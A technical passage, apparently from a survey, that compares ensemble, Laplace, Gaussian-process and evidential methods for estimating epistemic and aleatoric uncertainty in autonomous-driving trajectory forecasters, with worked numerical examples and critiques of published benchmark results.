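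Distelzweig and colleagues treat an ensemble as an approximate posterior that puts equal probability on each member and none on any other network. But Bayes' rule requires sampling networks in proportion to their plausibility, and training from random starting points doesn't do this. The approximation is also very coarse with three members, as in their experiments.

*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* compares dropout and an ensemble on the same forecaster, using drone recordings from six German motorway sites. The forecaster's network predicts acceleration and turning rate, and a model of vehicle motion converts these into a five-second path.

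| | Single network | Dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average displacement error (m) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Final displacement error (m) | 1.76 | 1.79 | 1.49 |
| Calibration error | – | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | – | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of uncertainty with error | – | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The ensemble clearly improved the predicted paths, but its uncertainty was no better than dropout's at identifying forecasts with large errors. The test scenes came from the same dataset as the training scenes, so the comparison doesn't show how either method behaves on an unfamiliar road.

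An ensemble of three networks needs about three times the memory and computation of one, which Distelzweig and colleagues acknowledge may be too much for real-time use. They suggest training one small network to imitate the ensemble, or varying only the final layer. Shao and colleagues describe BatchEnsemble, which reduces memory use by having all members share one weight matrix per layer. Each member multiplies the shared matrix, entry by entry, by its own matrix built from two lists of numbers. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the shared matrix has 262,144 entries and each member adds only 1,024 numbers. Shao and colleagues say this makes the uncertainty estimates slightly worse.

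### Measuring how much the forecasts disagree

With several networks standing in for the posterior, the earlier split of uncertainty by entropy becomes a simple sum. Write pₘ(y) for the probability that network m gives to manoeuvre y, and p̄(y) for the average over M networks. Because p̄ is itself an average of the pₘ, the entropy of the average forecast expands as follows:

total = −Σ_y p̄(y) log p̄(y) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σ_y pₘ(y) log p̄(y)

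The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the separate forecasts:

aleatoric = −(1/M) Σₘ Σ_y pₘ(y) log pₘ(y)

Subtracting the aleatoric part from the total gives the epistemic part:

epistemic = (1/M) Σₘ Σ_y pₘ(y) log [pₘ(y) / p̄(y)]

This is the average KL divergence between each network's forecast and the mean forecast. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the networks give the same probabilities. It is also the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which is how much seeing the outcome would reveal, on average, about which weights are right.

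The following table applies the formulas to two equally weighted networks and two manoeuvres, left and right. The values are in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms.

| Forecasts (left, right) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

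The 0.368 nats in the top row equal the 0.53 bits of the earlier roundabout example. In the bottom row, the epistemic part would still be zero if every driver turned right.

Most current forecasters output continuous positions instead of a short list of manoeuvres, and the entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no exact formula. Distelzweig and colleagues therefore estimate it by sampling:

1. Each of the M networks forecasts the scene, and the software fits a Gaussian mixture to the final positions of its paths.
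2. It draws N′ positions from each mixture. Pooled together, these N = M × N′ positions are samples from the average forecast.
3. For each pooled position yₙ, it averages the M densities and takes the logarithm. The mean of these logarithms, with the sign reversed, estimates the total.
4. For each network's own samples yₙᵐ, it takes the logarithm of that network's density alone. The mean over all networks, again with the sign reversed, estimates the aleatoric part.

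The difference is the estimated epistemic uncertainty:

epistemic ≈ −(1/N) Σₙ log [(1/M) Σₘ p(yₙ | x, Wₘ)] + (1/M) Σₘ (1/N′) Σₙ log p(yₙᵐ | x, Wₘ)

The true value of this quantity can't exceed log M, which is 0.69 nats for two networks and 1.10 for three. It reaches that limit once the forecasts stop overlapping. If two networks each predict a compact cluster, the epistemic uncertainty is about 0.69 whether the clusters are 10 or 100 metres apart, although the difference could matter greatly to a planner.

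The highway paper's split uses covariances, so it does take distance into account. Its epistemic variance measures how far each network's mean position lies from the overall mean, and the same two cases give 25 and 2,500 square metres. But it can miss disagreement about manoeuvres. If one network predicts that a car will go straight and another predicts an even split between left and right, both may have the same mean position. The epistemic variance is then zero, although the mutual information is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two networks.

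### A Gaussian around one solution

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that engineers have trained in the usual way. Training with a penalty on large weights leads to a peak of the posterior, W\*. If moving a weight slightly away from the peak makes the logged futures much less likely, the logs determine that weight precisely. If the fit barely changes, many other values are plausible. The approximation expresses this as a Gaussian:

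q(W) = N(W\*, H⁻¹)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at the peak, so high curvature means low variance. The method needs only one ordinary training run, but H has a row and a column for every weight. CoverNet's image encoder alone has about 25 million weights, so its H would have over 600 trillion entries. Researchers therefore simplify H or apply the method only to the output layer. Either way, the Gaussian covers only weight settings near one solution and leaves out distant ones that fit equally well.

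The two-anchor example shows how this changes a forecast. There, x is road curvature, anchor A follows the bend, and A's logit exceeds B's by wx with w fixed at 2. Now let w have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. At a given x, the logit gap has mean m = 2x and variance v = x². The average probability has no exact formula, but replacing the softmax's S-shaped curve with the very similar cumulative Gaussian curve gives the probit approximation:

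p(A | x) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

| Curvature feature x | Fixed weight | Uncertain weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 (edge of the training range) | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.95 |
| 10 | above 0.99999 | 0.96 |

At x = 5, the chance of anchor B rises from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 22. If 12% of drivers still take B there, as the earlier example supposed, the forecast now understates B by a factor of 2.6 instead of 2,600, so 0.95 is still too confident. The approximation also makes the method look better than it is, because the exact average is about 0.97, which understates B by a factor of four. For very large x, the exact average levels off at 0.977, the probability that w is positive, instead of approaching 1.

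A variance of 1, however, implies very little data. Each logged example reduces the variance of w by adding p(1 − p)x² to its inverse, which is about 0.105 for an example at x = 1. With a broad prior of variance 10, nine such examples reduce the variance to about 1. A thousand reduce it to 0.0095, and the probability of A at x = 5 is then 0.99993, almost the same as with a fixed weight. Yet the thousand examples include no data on how drivers behave at x = 5. They establish the slope only within the training range, and the model assumes that the same straight line continues beyond it.

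A posterior over weights therefore need not make the forecast much less confident away from the data. It represents uncertainty about the weights of a given model, and here every choice of weights gives a straight line. A model that allowed the line to bend beyond x = 1 would have choices of weights that fit the same thousand examples but give different predictions at x = 5.

### A Gaussian process as the output layer

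SNGP replaces the linear functions in the output layer with nonlinear ones. Its output layer approximates a Gaussian process, in which a training example affects a forecast only if its features are similar to those of the new scene. If two scenes have features a distance d apart, their similarity is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale that the designer sets. In the two-anchor example, the logs end at x = 1, so a scene at x = 5 is at least 4 away from every logged scene. With ℓ = 1, its similarity to any logged scene is at most about 0.0003, so the logs have almost no effect on the forecast and the probability of A returns to about 0.5. With ℓ = 4, the greatest similarity is 0.61, and the logs still influence the forecast strongly.

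Schlauch and colleagues tuned ℓ using log-likelihood on validation data. In a standard split, the validation scenes come from the same cities as the training scenes, so the tuned value may not suit unfamiliar roads.

An exact Gaussian process would require calculations that grow with the cube of the number of training examples. The SNGP approximates it with cosine functions of the encoder's features h:

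Φ(h) = √(2/m) cos(Ah + b)

The numbers in A and b are random and stay fixed, and m is the number of cosines, 1,024 in Schlauch and colleagues' model. Each anchor's logit is a weighted sum of these cosines, and training adjusts only the weights in that sum and the encoder. Since a cosine never exceeds 1, the logits can't grow without limit as they can in a ReLU network. A Laplace approximation then supplies the Gaussian over the output weights. For anchor c, its inverse covariance is

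I + Σᵢ pᵢ꜀(1 − pᵢ꜀) Φᵢ Φᵢᵀ

where I is the contribution of the prior and the sum runs over the training scenes. If a scene produces a pattern of cosines unlike those in training, this matrix gives its logits a high variance.

The method measures distance between features, so feature collapse would make it fail. Spectral normalisation guards against this. Many encoders consist of residual blocks, which add a correction g(h) to their input h. Spectral normalisation limits the factor s by which g can stretch the distance between two inputs. If s is below 1, two inputs a distance d apart remain at least (1 − s)d apart after the block. Schlauch and colleagues tune s as a hyperparameter and enforce the limit only approximately.

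Because the SNGP's encoder has one fixed set of weights, the method leaves out any disagreement between plausible encoders, such as one that keeps lane direction and another that keeps mainly speed. But it needs much less computation than the sampling methods. The version with prior knowledge took 8 hours to train, compared with 120 hours for the network with variational weights.

### Prior knowledge that vehicles stay on the road

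A prior centred on zero contains no information about driving. Schlauch and colleagues replaced it with one based on the rule that vehicles usually stay on the road. They trained the network in two stages.

In the first stage, the network learns to predict which of the 415 anchors stay within the drivable area of each logged scene. The map supplies the correct labels, so no one has to collect extra recordings. This training gives output weights θ₁ and, through the Laplace approximation, an inverse covariance P₁ that is large for combinations of weights that matter to the rule. In the second stage, the network learns which anchor each driver actually took, by minimising

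−log p(y | x, θ) + (λ/2)(θ − θ₁)ᵀ P₁ (θ − θ₁)

The second term penalises changes to the weights that matter for staying on the road and leaves the others freer to change. A simpler penalty keeps the encoder's weights close to their first-stage values. Drivers sometimes leave the road, and the network can still learn this if it happens often enough in the logs.

The rule may also counter the network's tendency to neglect the map when it is trained on logs of mostly straight driving, which a wider posterior would not do. The network can't learn which anchors stay on the road from past motion alone, so the first stage trains the encoder to keep lane and road-edge information. At a roundabout, this should make a path across the central island less probable. However, the labels come only from logged scenes, so the network has to generalise the rule to road shapes that those scenes don't include.

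Manas and colleagues extended the method in SHIFT. They added a layer for noise that varies from scene to scene, and rules about red lights, right of way and pedestrian crossings. A language model turned written rules into short programs that label the anchors, and human experts checked the programs. On the full nuScenes dataset, plain CoverNet had a negative log-likelihood of 3.47. The SNGP lowered it to 3.23, and adding the rules lowered it to 3.15. The noise layer did not lower it further, but it reduced the average error of the most likely path from 4.31 to 4.15 metres.

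The rules helped more when data were scarce, as a useful prior should. They improved the SNGP's average ranking of the correct anchor from 13.3 to 11.9 out of 415 with all the data, and from 25.2 to 17.8 with a tenth of it.

The on-road rule alone had little measurable effect in SHIFT. The negative log-likelihood was 3.19 with no rules, 3.20 with only the on-road rule and 3.17 with only the stopping rules, though Manas and colleagues credit the on-road rule with better calibration. These tests used cities the model had trained on, where the logs already contain plenty of evidence about where the road is. Training in one city and forecasting in another, as in the tests described later, is a better way to measure the rule's value.

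### Posteriors that need only one pass

There is little time to repeat a forecast while a car is driving, so recent work has concentrated on the output layer. SHIFT takes 7.4 milliseconds per forecast, compared with 5.6 for CoverNet on the same graphics processor. SHIFT still averages over random samples, but these involve only the output weights, so the computationally heavy encoder runs once.

Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026), in *SPARC*, removed the sampling as well. Their model forecasts human body poses, but the same calculation could apply to any forecaster whose final layer is linear and whose errors are roughly Gaussian. If φ is the list of features entering that layer, uncertainty about the layer's weights multiplies the forecast's covariance by

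κ = 1 + φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ, with Λ = λ₀I + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ

The sum runs over the training examples, and λ₀ comes from the prior. The software computes Λ⁻¹ once after training, so each new forecast needs only a small matrix calculation. κ stays close to 1 when the features point in a direction that was common in training, and rises when that direction was rare. On a standard motion-capture dataset, the tenth of cases with the highest κ had 1.79 times the average error. Discarding those cases reduced the average error by about 9%.

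The formula for κ uses only features, not recorded futures, so κ won't rise if drivers in a new city behave differently on streets that look familiar. Feature collapse would also keep κ low. Hossain and colleagues therefore caution against treating κ as a universal detector of unfamiliar inputs.

### Errors that averaging can add or leave in place

Averaging over weights can make a forecast worse when the inputs change. Suppose one input, such as a marker for tram lanes, is always zero in the logs. Its weight never affects the fit, so the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. Training a single network with a penalty on large weights sets this weight to zero, so the network ignores the marker. The Bayesian average instead includes many arbitrary values of the weight, which affect the forecast when the road has tram lanes or a sensor fault fills the input with noise.

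In the two-anchor example at x = 1, suppose the extra weight has a prior variance of 1 and receives a faulty input of 5. The weight then adds 25 to the variance of the logit gap, and by the probit approximation the probability of A falls from a correct 0.88 to 0.65. In a deep network, the arbitrary values also pass through later layers and can change which anchor gets the highest probability. Izmailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for this kind of reason, a carefully computed Bayesian average can be less accurate than a single set of weights.

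The extra doubt is appropriate if tram lanes do change how people drive, since the single network is then wrong to ignore them. If the input is only noise, the extra doubt is a fault, and a prior with a smaller variance on unused weights would reduce it. Ensembles largely avoid the problem if training penalises large weights, because the penalty pushes the unused weight close to zero in every member. Without the penalty, the weight stays at its random starting value in each member.

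Wimmer and colleagues (2023) question whether conditional entropy and mutual information are appropriate measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. One difficulty is that mutual information can be higher for two firm, opposite forecasts than for complete ignorance. Suppose there are two possible manoeuvres and a forecaster has no information, so that every probability of a left turn between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The total uncertainty is 0.693 nats and the average entropy is 0.5, so the mutual information is 0.193. For two networks that forecast (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it is 0.368.

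This is a serious problem if a planner uses the number as a measure of missing knowledge. It matters less if the planner only needs a score that is usually higher in unfamiliar scenes. Researchers can test for that directly, as Distelzweig and colleagues did with altered driving scenes.

No measure of disagreement can reveal an error that every network shares. Ensemble members usually share training logs and inputs, and in CoverNet's case they also share fixed anchors. Distelzweig and colleagues combined three different forecasters, LaPred, LAformer and PGP, partly to get more varied predictions. Different designs make identical mistakes less likely, but all three learned from the same recordings. An on-road prior adds information that the recorded paths may lack, though it would make predictions worse if the car's map wrongly showed a road across a roundabout's central island.

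## Putting a distribution over the forecast's component parameters

Some forecasters use a single setting of the weights and treat the forecast's parameters as uncertain, which takes less computation than averaging over many settings. An ordinary mixture forecaster might place a component 20 metres ahead of a vehicle, with a standard deviation of 1.3 metres. These forecasters instead output a distribution over that component's mean and standard deviation, or over the probability of each anchor.

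The main advantage is speed, because one pass through one network produces the whole distribution. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Motion Prediction with Variational Bayesian Mixture* (Lu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 51 milliseconds per forecast for its model, SeNeVA, and 1,590 milliseconds for a deep ensemble. But the network that outputs the distribution is still a point-estimate network, so its uncertainty estimate may be as unreliable on a new road as its forecast.

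### GNeVA's distribution over end positions

GNeVA, the forecaster that Lu and colleagues proposed, first predicts where a vehicle will be three seconds from now and then fills in the path. It assumes that the end position accounts for most of the uncertainty. The forecast of that position is a mixture of Gaussians, and each component has a mean μ (the centre of a cluster on the map) and a precision Λ. Precision is the inverse of covariance, so a tight cluster has a high precision. GNeVA treats both the mean and the precision as unknown:

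Λ ~ Wishart(V, ν)

μ given Λ ~ N(η, (βΛ)⁻¹)

The Wishart is a standard distribution over precision matrices, with an average of νV. The two lines define a Normal-Wishart distribution. Roughly, β is the number of observations that support the mean, and ν is the number that support the precision. The prior has the same form, with parameters η₀, β₀, V₀ and ν₀ that are adjusted during training and are the same for all scenes.

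GNeVA makes a forecast in these steps:

1. Encoders turn the map, the target vehicle's history and the histories of surrounding vehicles into features.
2. A network that receives the map and the traffic features outputs η and β for each component.
3. A second network outputs V and ν. According to the paper's text, it receives only the traffic features.
4. A third network, the proxy network, outputs a probability for each component.
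5. The model averages over all possible means and precisions, which turns each Gaussian into a Student-t distribution with heavier tails.
6. A selection procedure picks likely end positions that are well apart, and a separate network draws a path to each.

Step 5 needs no sampling because the Normal-Wishart is conjugate to the Gaussian, which means that the average has an exact formula. Each component's forecast of the end position is a Student-t with ν − 1 degrees of freedom, centre η and scale matrix

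S = (β + 1) / (β(ν − 1)) · V⁻¹

The proxy network is needed because the logs don't record which component a driver belonged to. During training, the model can compare the true end position with every component and divide the responsibility among them. The car can't make that comparison when it is forecasting, so the proxy network learns to predict the division from the scene alone.

The proxy network outputs one set of probabilities, with no distribution over them. In the earlier roundabout example, some plausible settings of the weights gave the first exit a probability of 90% and others gave it 10%. GNeVA can't represent that difference, because it puts distributions only over where each component lies and how wide it is.

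The selection procedure also discards much of the distribution. It takes the most probable end position, removes every candidate whose surrounding circle overlaps the chosen position's circle, and repeats. With Lu and colleagues' 2-metre radius, the chosen positions are at least 4 metres apart. The published tests score the resulting paths by distance and miss rate, so they don't measure whether the Student-t tails have the right weight.

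### One component in numbers

Suppose that for one component the networks output V⁻¹ = 8 m² times the identity matrix, ν = 5 and β = 4. The forecast is then a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom and a scale of 5/(4 × 4) × 8 = 2.5 m² along each axis. For a circular Student-t in two dimensions with d degrees of freedom and scale s², the probability of an end position more than R metres from the centre is

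(1 + R² / (d s²))^(−d/2)

For R = 5 this gives (1 + 25/10)⁻² = 0.082, or about 8%.

A forecaster that ignored the uncertainty about the precision might use its expected value, νV, which is 5/8 per square metre and gives a covariance of 1.6 m². A Gaussian with this covariance assigns a probability of exp(−25/3.2), or about 0.04%, to outcomes beyond 5 metres, roughly 200 times less than a forecast that includes the uncertainty.

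| Forecast for the end position | Beyond 5 m | Beyond 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Student-t, scale 2.5 m² | 8.2% | 0.8% |
| Gaussian with the expected precision (covariance 1.6 m²) | 0.04% | practically 0 |
| Gaussian with the same total covariance as the Student-t (5 m²) | 8.2% | 0.005% |

The last row is the fairer comparison with a point-estimate network. If end positions followed this Student-t, an ordinary network would learn a covariance of 5 m², not 1.6 m². It would match the Student-t's probability at 5 metres and give a lower one only at larger distances. A point-estimate network could also output the Student-t's scale and degrees of freedom directly. So although heavy tails give large errors more probability, they are not in themselves evidence of a posterior.

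The Normal-Wishart adds a way to split the 5 m² into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The aleatoric part is the expected covariance of drivers around the component's mean, V⁻¹/(ν − 3) = 4 m². The epistemic part is the uncertainty about the mean itself, which is the aleatoric part divided by β, or 1 m². Uncertainty about the covariance appears only in the heavier tails.

### Whether a new map can widen the forecast

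The paper is inconsistent about which inputs determine the precision. In the text, Lu and colleagues argue that uncertainty comes from the changing surroundings, not from the static map, so they leave the map out to avoid spurious correlations. But in their formula for the joint posterior, the precision depends only on the map. The formula is probably a misprint, because the supplement matches the text: its traffic module drops the map features because they don't change over time. The README in the paper's code repository, *GNeVA*, doesn't settle the matter, as it contains only the paper's title, its authors and the words "Coming soon...".

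The difference matters when the road layout is new. Suppose two cars have identical histories and surrounding traffic, but one is approaching a familiar crossroads and the other the first roundabout the model has encountered. If the text is right, V and ν are the same for both cars, so the expected spread of drivers around each component's mean can't grow at the roundabout, however unfamiliar the map is. It also can't shrink there, which is the protection against spurious correlations that Lu and colleagues wanted.

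The roundabout can still affect the component means, the component probabilities and β. In the numerical example, lowering β from 4 to 1 raises the Student-t's scale from 2.5 to 4 m², and lowering it to 0.1 raises the scale to 22 m². An unfamiliar map could therefore widen the forecast by lowering β. In an example from Lu and colleagues, with the traffic held constant, the components spread out when the model received 5 metres of surrounding map and drew together again when it received 10. But training constrains β only on logged maps, and nothing requires it to fall on others.

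If the formula were right instead, the roundabout could change V and ν directly. The forecast could widen more easily, but it could also narrow. Unusual traffic, such as a swerving car on a familiar street, would leave the precision unchanged.

### SeNeVA's latent variables

SeNeVA forecasts a path as a series of displacements, one for each time step. Each of its six components generates its own sequence of latent variables, random numbers that represent unobserved influences on the path. One network outputs a Gaussian for the first latent variable given the scene, and a recurrent network outputs a Gaussian for each later one given its predecessor. A decoder shared by all six components converts each latent variable, together with the scene features, into a mean and covariance for the next displacement. The displacements add up to the vehicle's position, and their covariances add up to an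 ellipse that grows with time.

The latent variables let each component represent a richer range of paths, but they don't represent uncertainty from a lack of data. Suppose that at a familiar junction half the drivers brake early and half brake late. A latent variable could represent this difference, and its distribution should stay just as wide after training on another ten thousand drivers. This uncertainty is aleatoric because it comes from real variation between drivers.

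As its measure of uncertainty, SeNeVA reports a total entropy. The supplement to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Motion Prediction with Variational Bayesian Mixture* defines this as the sum of three parts:

total = average entropy of the path given the latent variables + average entropy of the latent variables + entropy of the choice of component

None of these parts is epistemic. The last one is always log 6, or 1.79 nats, because it uses a fixed prior that gives all six components equal probability. It has the same value on a straight road, where SeNeVA's assignment network (its equivalent of GNeVA's proxy network) may give one component 99% probability, and at a junction where the network splits the probability evenly.

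The total entropy also depends on the arbitrary scale of the latent variables. If every value of one latent variable doubled and the decoder halved it again, the forecast would stay the same, but the total entropy would rise by 0.69 nats at each time step. Because this shift is the same for every scene under one trained model, comparing two scenes is still meaningful, but comparing SeNeVA's entropy with another model's is not. Even within one model, a higher entropy could come from an unfamiliar road or from a familiar one where drivers behave unpredictably.

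### Counting evidence for each anchor

Evidential networks for classification place the distribution on the anchor probabilities, which is where the roundabout example needs it. They output a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number αₖ for each anchor k. These act like counts of how often drivers took each anchor in similar scenes. With α₀ as their total, the forecast probability is pₖ = αₖ/α₀, and its standard deviation is

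√(pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (α₀ + 1))

This distinguishes the two scenes that looked identical to a planner:

| Scene | Evidence for the two options | Forecast | Standard deviation of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction with many similar logs | 501 and 501 | 50/50 | 0.016 |
| Roundabout with no similar logs | 1 and 1 | 50/50 | 0.29 |

The difficulty is getting a network to output low evidence at the roundabout when training never showed it one. Posterior Network, a method that Itkina and Kochenderfer adapted to driving, addresses this by calculating the evidence from a density:

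αₖ = 1 + Nₖ · rₖ(h)

Here h is a short list of features that an encoder extracts from the scene, Nₖ is the number of training examples of anchor k, and rₖ(h) is the density of those examples at h. A normalising flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one, estimates the density. The density integrates to one, so Nₖ fixes the total evidence for anchor k, and more evidence in one part of the feature space leaves less for the rest.

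Suppose the logs contain 600 left turns and 400 right turns. At a familiar junction where the densities are 0.5 for left and 0.25 for right, the evidence is 301 for left and 101 for right, and the forecast is 75% left. In a scene where both densities are 0.001, the evidence is 1.6 for left and 1.4 for right, and the forecast is 53% left. As the densities approach zero, the forecast approaches 50/50 and is based on almost no evidence.

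However, the evidence depends on density, which changes with the scale of the feature space, so it is not a literal count of similar scenes. If an encoder halved the values of all four features, the density at each point would rise by a factor of 16, and so would the evidence beyond the initial 1. The method would also fail under feature collapse, because a roundabout with the same features as a bend would receive the bend's full evidence.

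### Separate evidence for motion, map and traffic

Itkina and Kochenderfer's model, Interpretable Self-Aware Prediction (ISAP), calculates evidence separately for the vehicle's past motion, the map and the surrounding traffic. Each has its own four features and its own densities. The purpose is to let an engineer or a planner identify what is unfamiliar, instead of only detecting that something is.

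ISAP trains decoders to reconstruct the past motion, the map and the traffic, so that each list represents its own subject. This should also reduce feature collapse, because a decoder couldn't reconstruct the shape of the road if the encoder had discarded it. The protection is incomplete for the map and the traffic, because their decoders use 4,096 features from the layer before the final four features. Information could still be lost in that last step, and the density uses only the final four.

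ISAP then takes an equal average of the evidence:

α = (α_motion + α_map + α_traffic) / 3

It uses CoverNet's format with 64 anchors. Each anchor starts with evidence of 1, so the total falls to 64 when nothing about the scene is familiar. The forecast then gives every anchor the same probability, about 1.6%, including any that would take the car off the road. A designer could give on-road anchors larger starting values, much as Schlauch and colleagues did with their prior over weights.

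Averaging can hide an unfamiliar map. Suppose that the motion and traffic evidence each total 1,000, of which 970 supports going straight, while the map evidence is at its minimum of 64. The average total is 688, compared with 1,000 if the map evidence matched the other two. The forecast probability of going straight is (970 + 1 + 970)/2,064, or 94%. Although the model has learned nothing about this kind of road, the probability is only three points below the 97% it would give with a familiar map. A planner could detect the problem only by checking the map evidence separately or by using the smallest of the three totals.

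Itkina and Kochenderfer also report that the flows can be brittle and slow to train, and don't scale well to long lists of features. In their tests on held-out roads and speeds, ISAP detected unfamiliar scenes better than ensembles did.

### Evidential regression

Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, combine a Dirichlet over six candidate paths with a distribution over positions. They treat each coordinate at each time step separately and use the Normal-inverse-gamma distribution, a one-dimensional relative of GNeVA's Normal-Wishart. For each coordinate, the network outputs a mean m, a strength n for that mean, a shape a and a scale b. The uncertainties are

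aleatoric = b / (a − 1)

epistemic = b / (n(a − 1))

The software adds the two kinds of uncertainty, sums over both coordinates and averages over the time steps of each path. It then multiplies by 6/α₀, which is 1 if the Dirichlet has no evidence beyond its starting values, and averages over the six paths to get one score per road user. The score is fast to compute, at 5.6 milliseconds per forecast, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty as the formulas do.

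The separation itself is doubtful, because different splits give exactly the same forecast. *Trust It or Not* (2026), which applies the same distribution to three-dimensional reconstruction, gives the forecast for one coordinate as a Student-t with 2a degrees of freedom and a squared scale of b(1 + n)/(na). In this expression, n and b can compensate for each other. With a = 3, all the rows below give the same Student-t, with a squared scale of 2 m² and a total variance of 3 m²:

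| n | b | Aleatoric (m²) | Epistemic (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Recorded positions can't show which row is right, because any given position has the same probability under every row. The split is determined only by two terms that Marvi and colleagues add to the training loss. The first is a penalty equal to the size of the error times 2n + a, which for a given forecast is lowest for the row with the smallest n. The second is a KL term that pulls the distribution towards a prior with minimal evidence. The designer chooses that prior and the strength of both terms, so the epistemic figure depends on those choices as well as the data.

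The Dirichlet has a related weakness. Its main loss includes the term Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(α₀ + 1), which shrinks as the total evidence α₀ grows. For a 50/50 forecast, the term is 0.167 when α₀ is 2 and 0.005 when α₀ is 100. The model can therefore reduce this term by raising α₀ even if the logs contain few similar scenes, and again only a regularising term discourages this.

### Fixed weights behind the posterior

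Lu and colleagues say that GNeVA's priors account for the epistemic uncertainty of the mixture's parameters. Training the model a second time is one way to test this claim. Suppose that at a roundabout the first network outputs the component in the numerical example, with a standard deviation of 1 metre for the mean. A second network, trained from a different random seed, outputs the same β, ν and V but places the mean 12 metres away. Each network's epistemic variance is 1 m² per axis. The disagreement between the networks adds another 36 m² along the line joining the two means, and neither network's posterior includes it.

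GNeVA's posterior is therefore a distribution over μ and Λ given one setting of the network's weights, so underspecification and feature collapse can make it overconfident too. Lu and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem when GNeVA lost accuracy after moving from a less varied dataset to a more varied one. They suggested that its network may not have learned a general enough mapping from observations to posterior parameters.

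A further test is whether the uncertainty falls as relevant data accumulate, as it does under textbook Bayesian updating. For example, if the prior has β₀ = 3 and ν₀ = 4, and a thousand drivers pass through the same junction and all belong to one component, the posterior has β = 1,003 and ν = 1,004. The variance of the component's mean is then about a thousandth of the drivers' own variance.

GNeVA doesn't pool drivers in this way. Its training objective gives every logged scene its own posterior, and its own KL penalty for departing from the prior, although each scene records only one end position. Let r be the average share of responsibility that a component takes for the end positions in scenes of a given kind. Setting the derivatives of the objective to zero shows that the best outputs for those scenes are

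β = β₀ + r and ν = ν₀ + r

Because r is a share, it can't exceed 1, so with the same prior the best possible network outputs at most β = 4 and ν = 5, the values in the numerical example. This limit is the same whether the logs contain ten such scenes or ten thousand. The outputs describe the uncertainty that would remain after watching a single driver. Training can change β₀ and ν₀ as data accumulate, but all scenes share them, so their values can't differ between a well-covered junction and a rare one. A component's β also varies with r, but r measures how often drivers follow that component, not how many drivers the logs contain.

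The same calculation applies to the loss that Itkina and Kochenderfer use for the Dirichlet. If training could set the evidence freely in each scene, the loss would be lowest at αₖ = 1 + fₖ, where fₖ is the share of drivers who take anchor k. The total for 64 anchors would then be 65 in every familiar scene, barely above the 64 that represents complete ignorance. ISAP's trained model is not at that optimum. In the test on faster road users, the average total was 0.145 times its value in familiar scenes, and since it can't be below 64, the familiar average must have been at least 441. ISAP ties the evidence to densities, so training can't set it freely scene by scene. The density formula therefore matters, because the loss alone does little to encourage high evidence where data are plentiful.

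### Published objections and the replies to them

*ELLIPSE* (2026), which uses evidential regression to predict waypoints from point clouds, warns that the method's uncertainty may be more a proxy for the size of the error than a faithful estimate. Training fits the uncertainty to errors in familiar scenes, so on an unfamiliar input the predicted path can be badly wrong without a matching rise in uncertainty. This could happen with the loss that Marvi and colleagues use, because its penalty on n depends only on the size of the errors in logged scenes.

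Marvi and colleagues cite evidence that models' predicted aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are strongly correlated. Their formulas make this likely, because the epistemic part is the aleatoric part divided by n. If n varies little from scene to scene, the two rise and fall together, and a junction with unpredictable drivers will get a high epistemic uncertainty even if the training data covered it well. GNeVA's epistemic part has the same structure, with β in place of n.

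Marvi and colleagues report good results for the approach on Argoverse 1 and 2. They built on HiVT and compared their version with the original, dropout and a deep ensemble. They also measured how the error falls as the most uncertain forecasts are left out, and summarised this as the area under a rejection curve. Lower is better for both the error and the area.

| | HiVT | Dropout | Deep ensemble | Evidential (positions and paths) |
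|---|---|---|---|---|
| minADE, Argoverse 2 (m) | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Rejection area, Argoverse 2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Rejection area divided by minADE | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| minADE, Argoverse 1 (m) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Rejection area, Argoverse 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Rejection area divided by minADE | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The evidential model predicted the most accurate paths on both datasets, though the gain on Argoverse 1 was slight. Its rejection area was also the lowest or joint lowest, but that area shrinks whenever a model makes smaller errors overall. Dividing by minADE roughly corrects for this, and the advantage then disappears. The model's uncertainty score identified bad forecasts about as well as those of the other methods, and slightly worse on Argoverse 2. On Argoverse 1, the Dirichlet reduced the calibration error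 of the path probabilities from 0.05 to below 0.01. Marvi and colleagues trained and tested within each dataset and included no out-of-distribution test.

Their data-selection experiment is closer to a test of epistemic uncertainty. They trained a model on half of Argoverse 2, then added another quarter of the dataset, chosen from the remaining half in one of three ways. Adding random scenes reduced minADE from 0.86 to 0.85 metres. Adding the scenes with the highest uncertainty scores reduced it to 0.81, as did adding those with the largest errors. Training on all the data gave 0.83. Selecting useful examples without the true paths is valuable, and epistemic uncertainty should make it possible.

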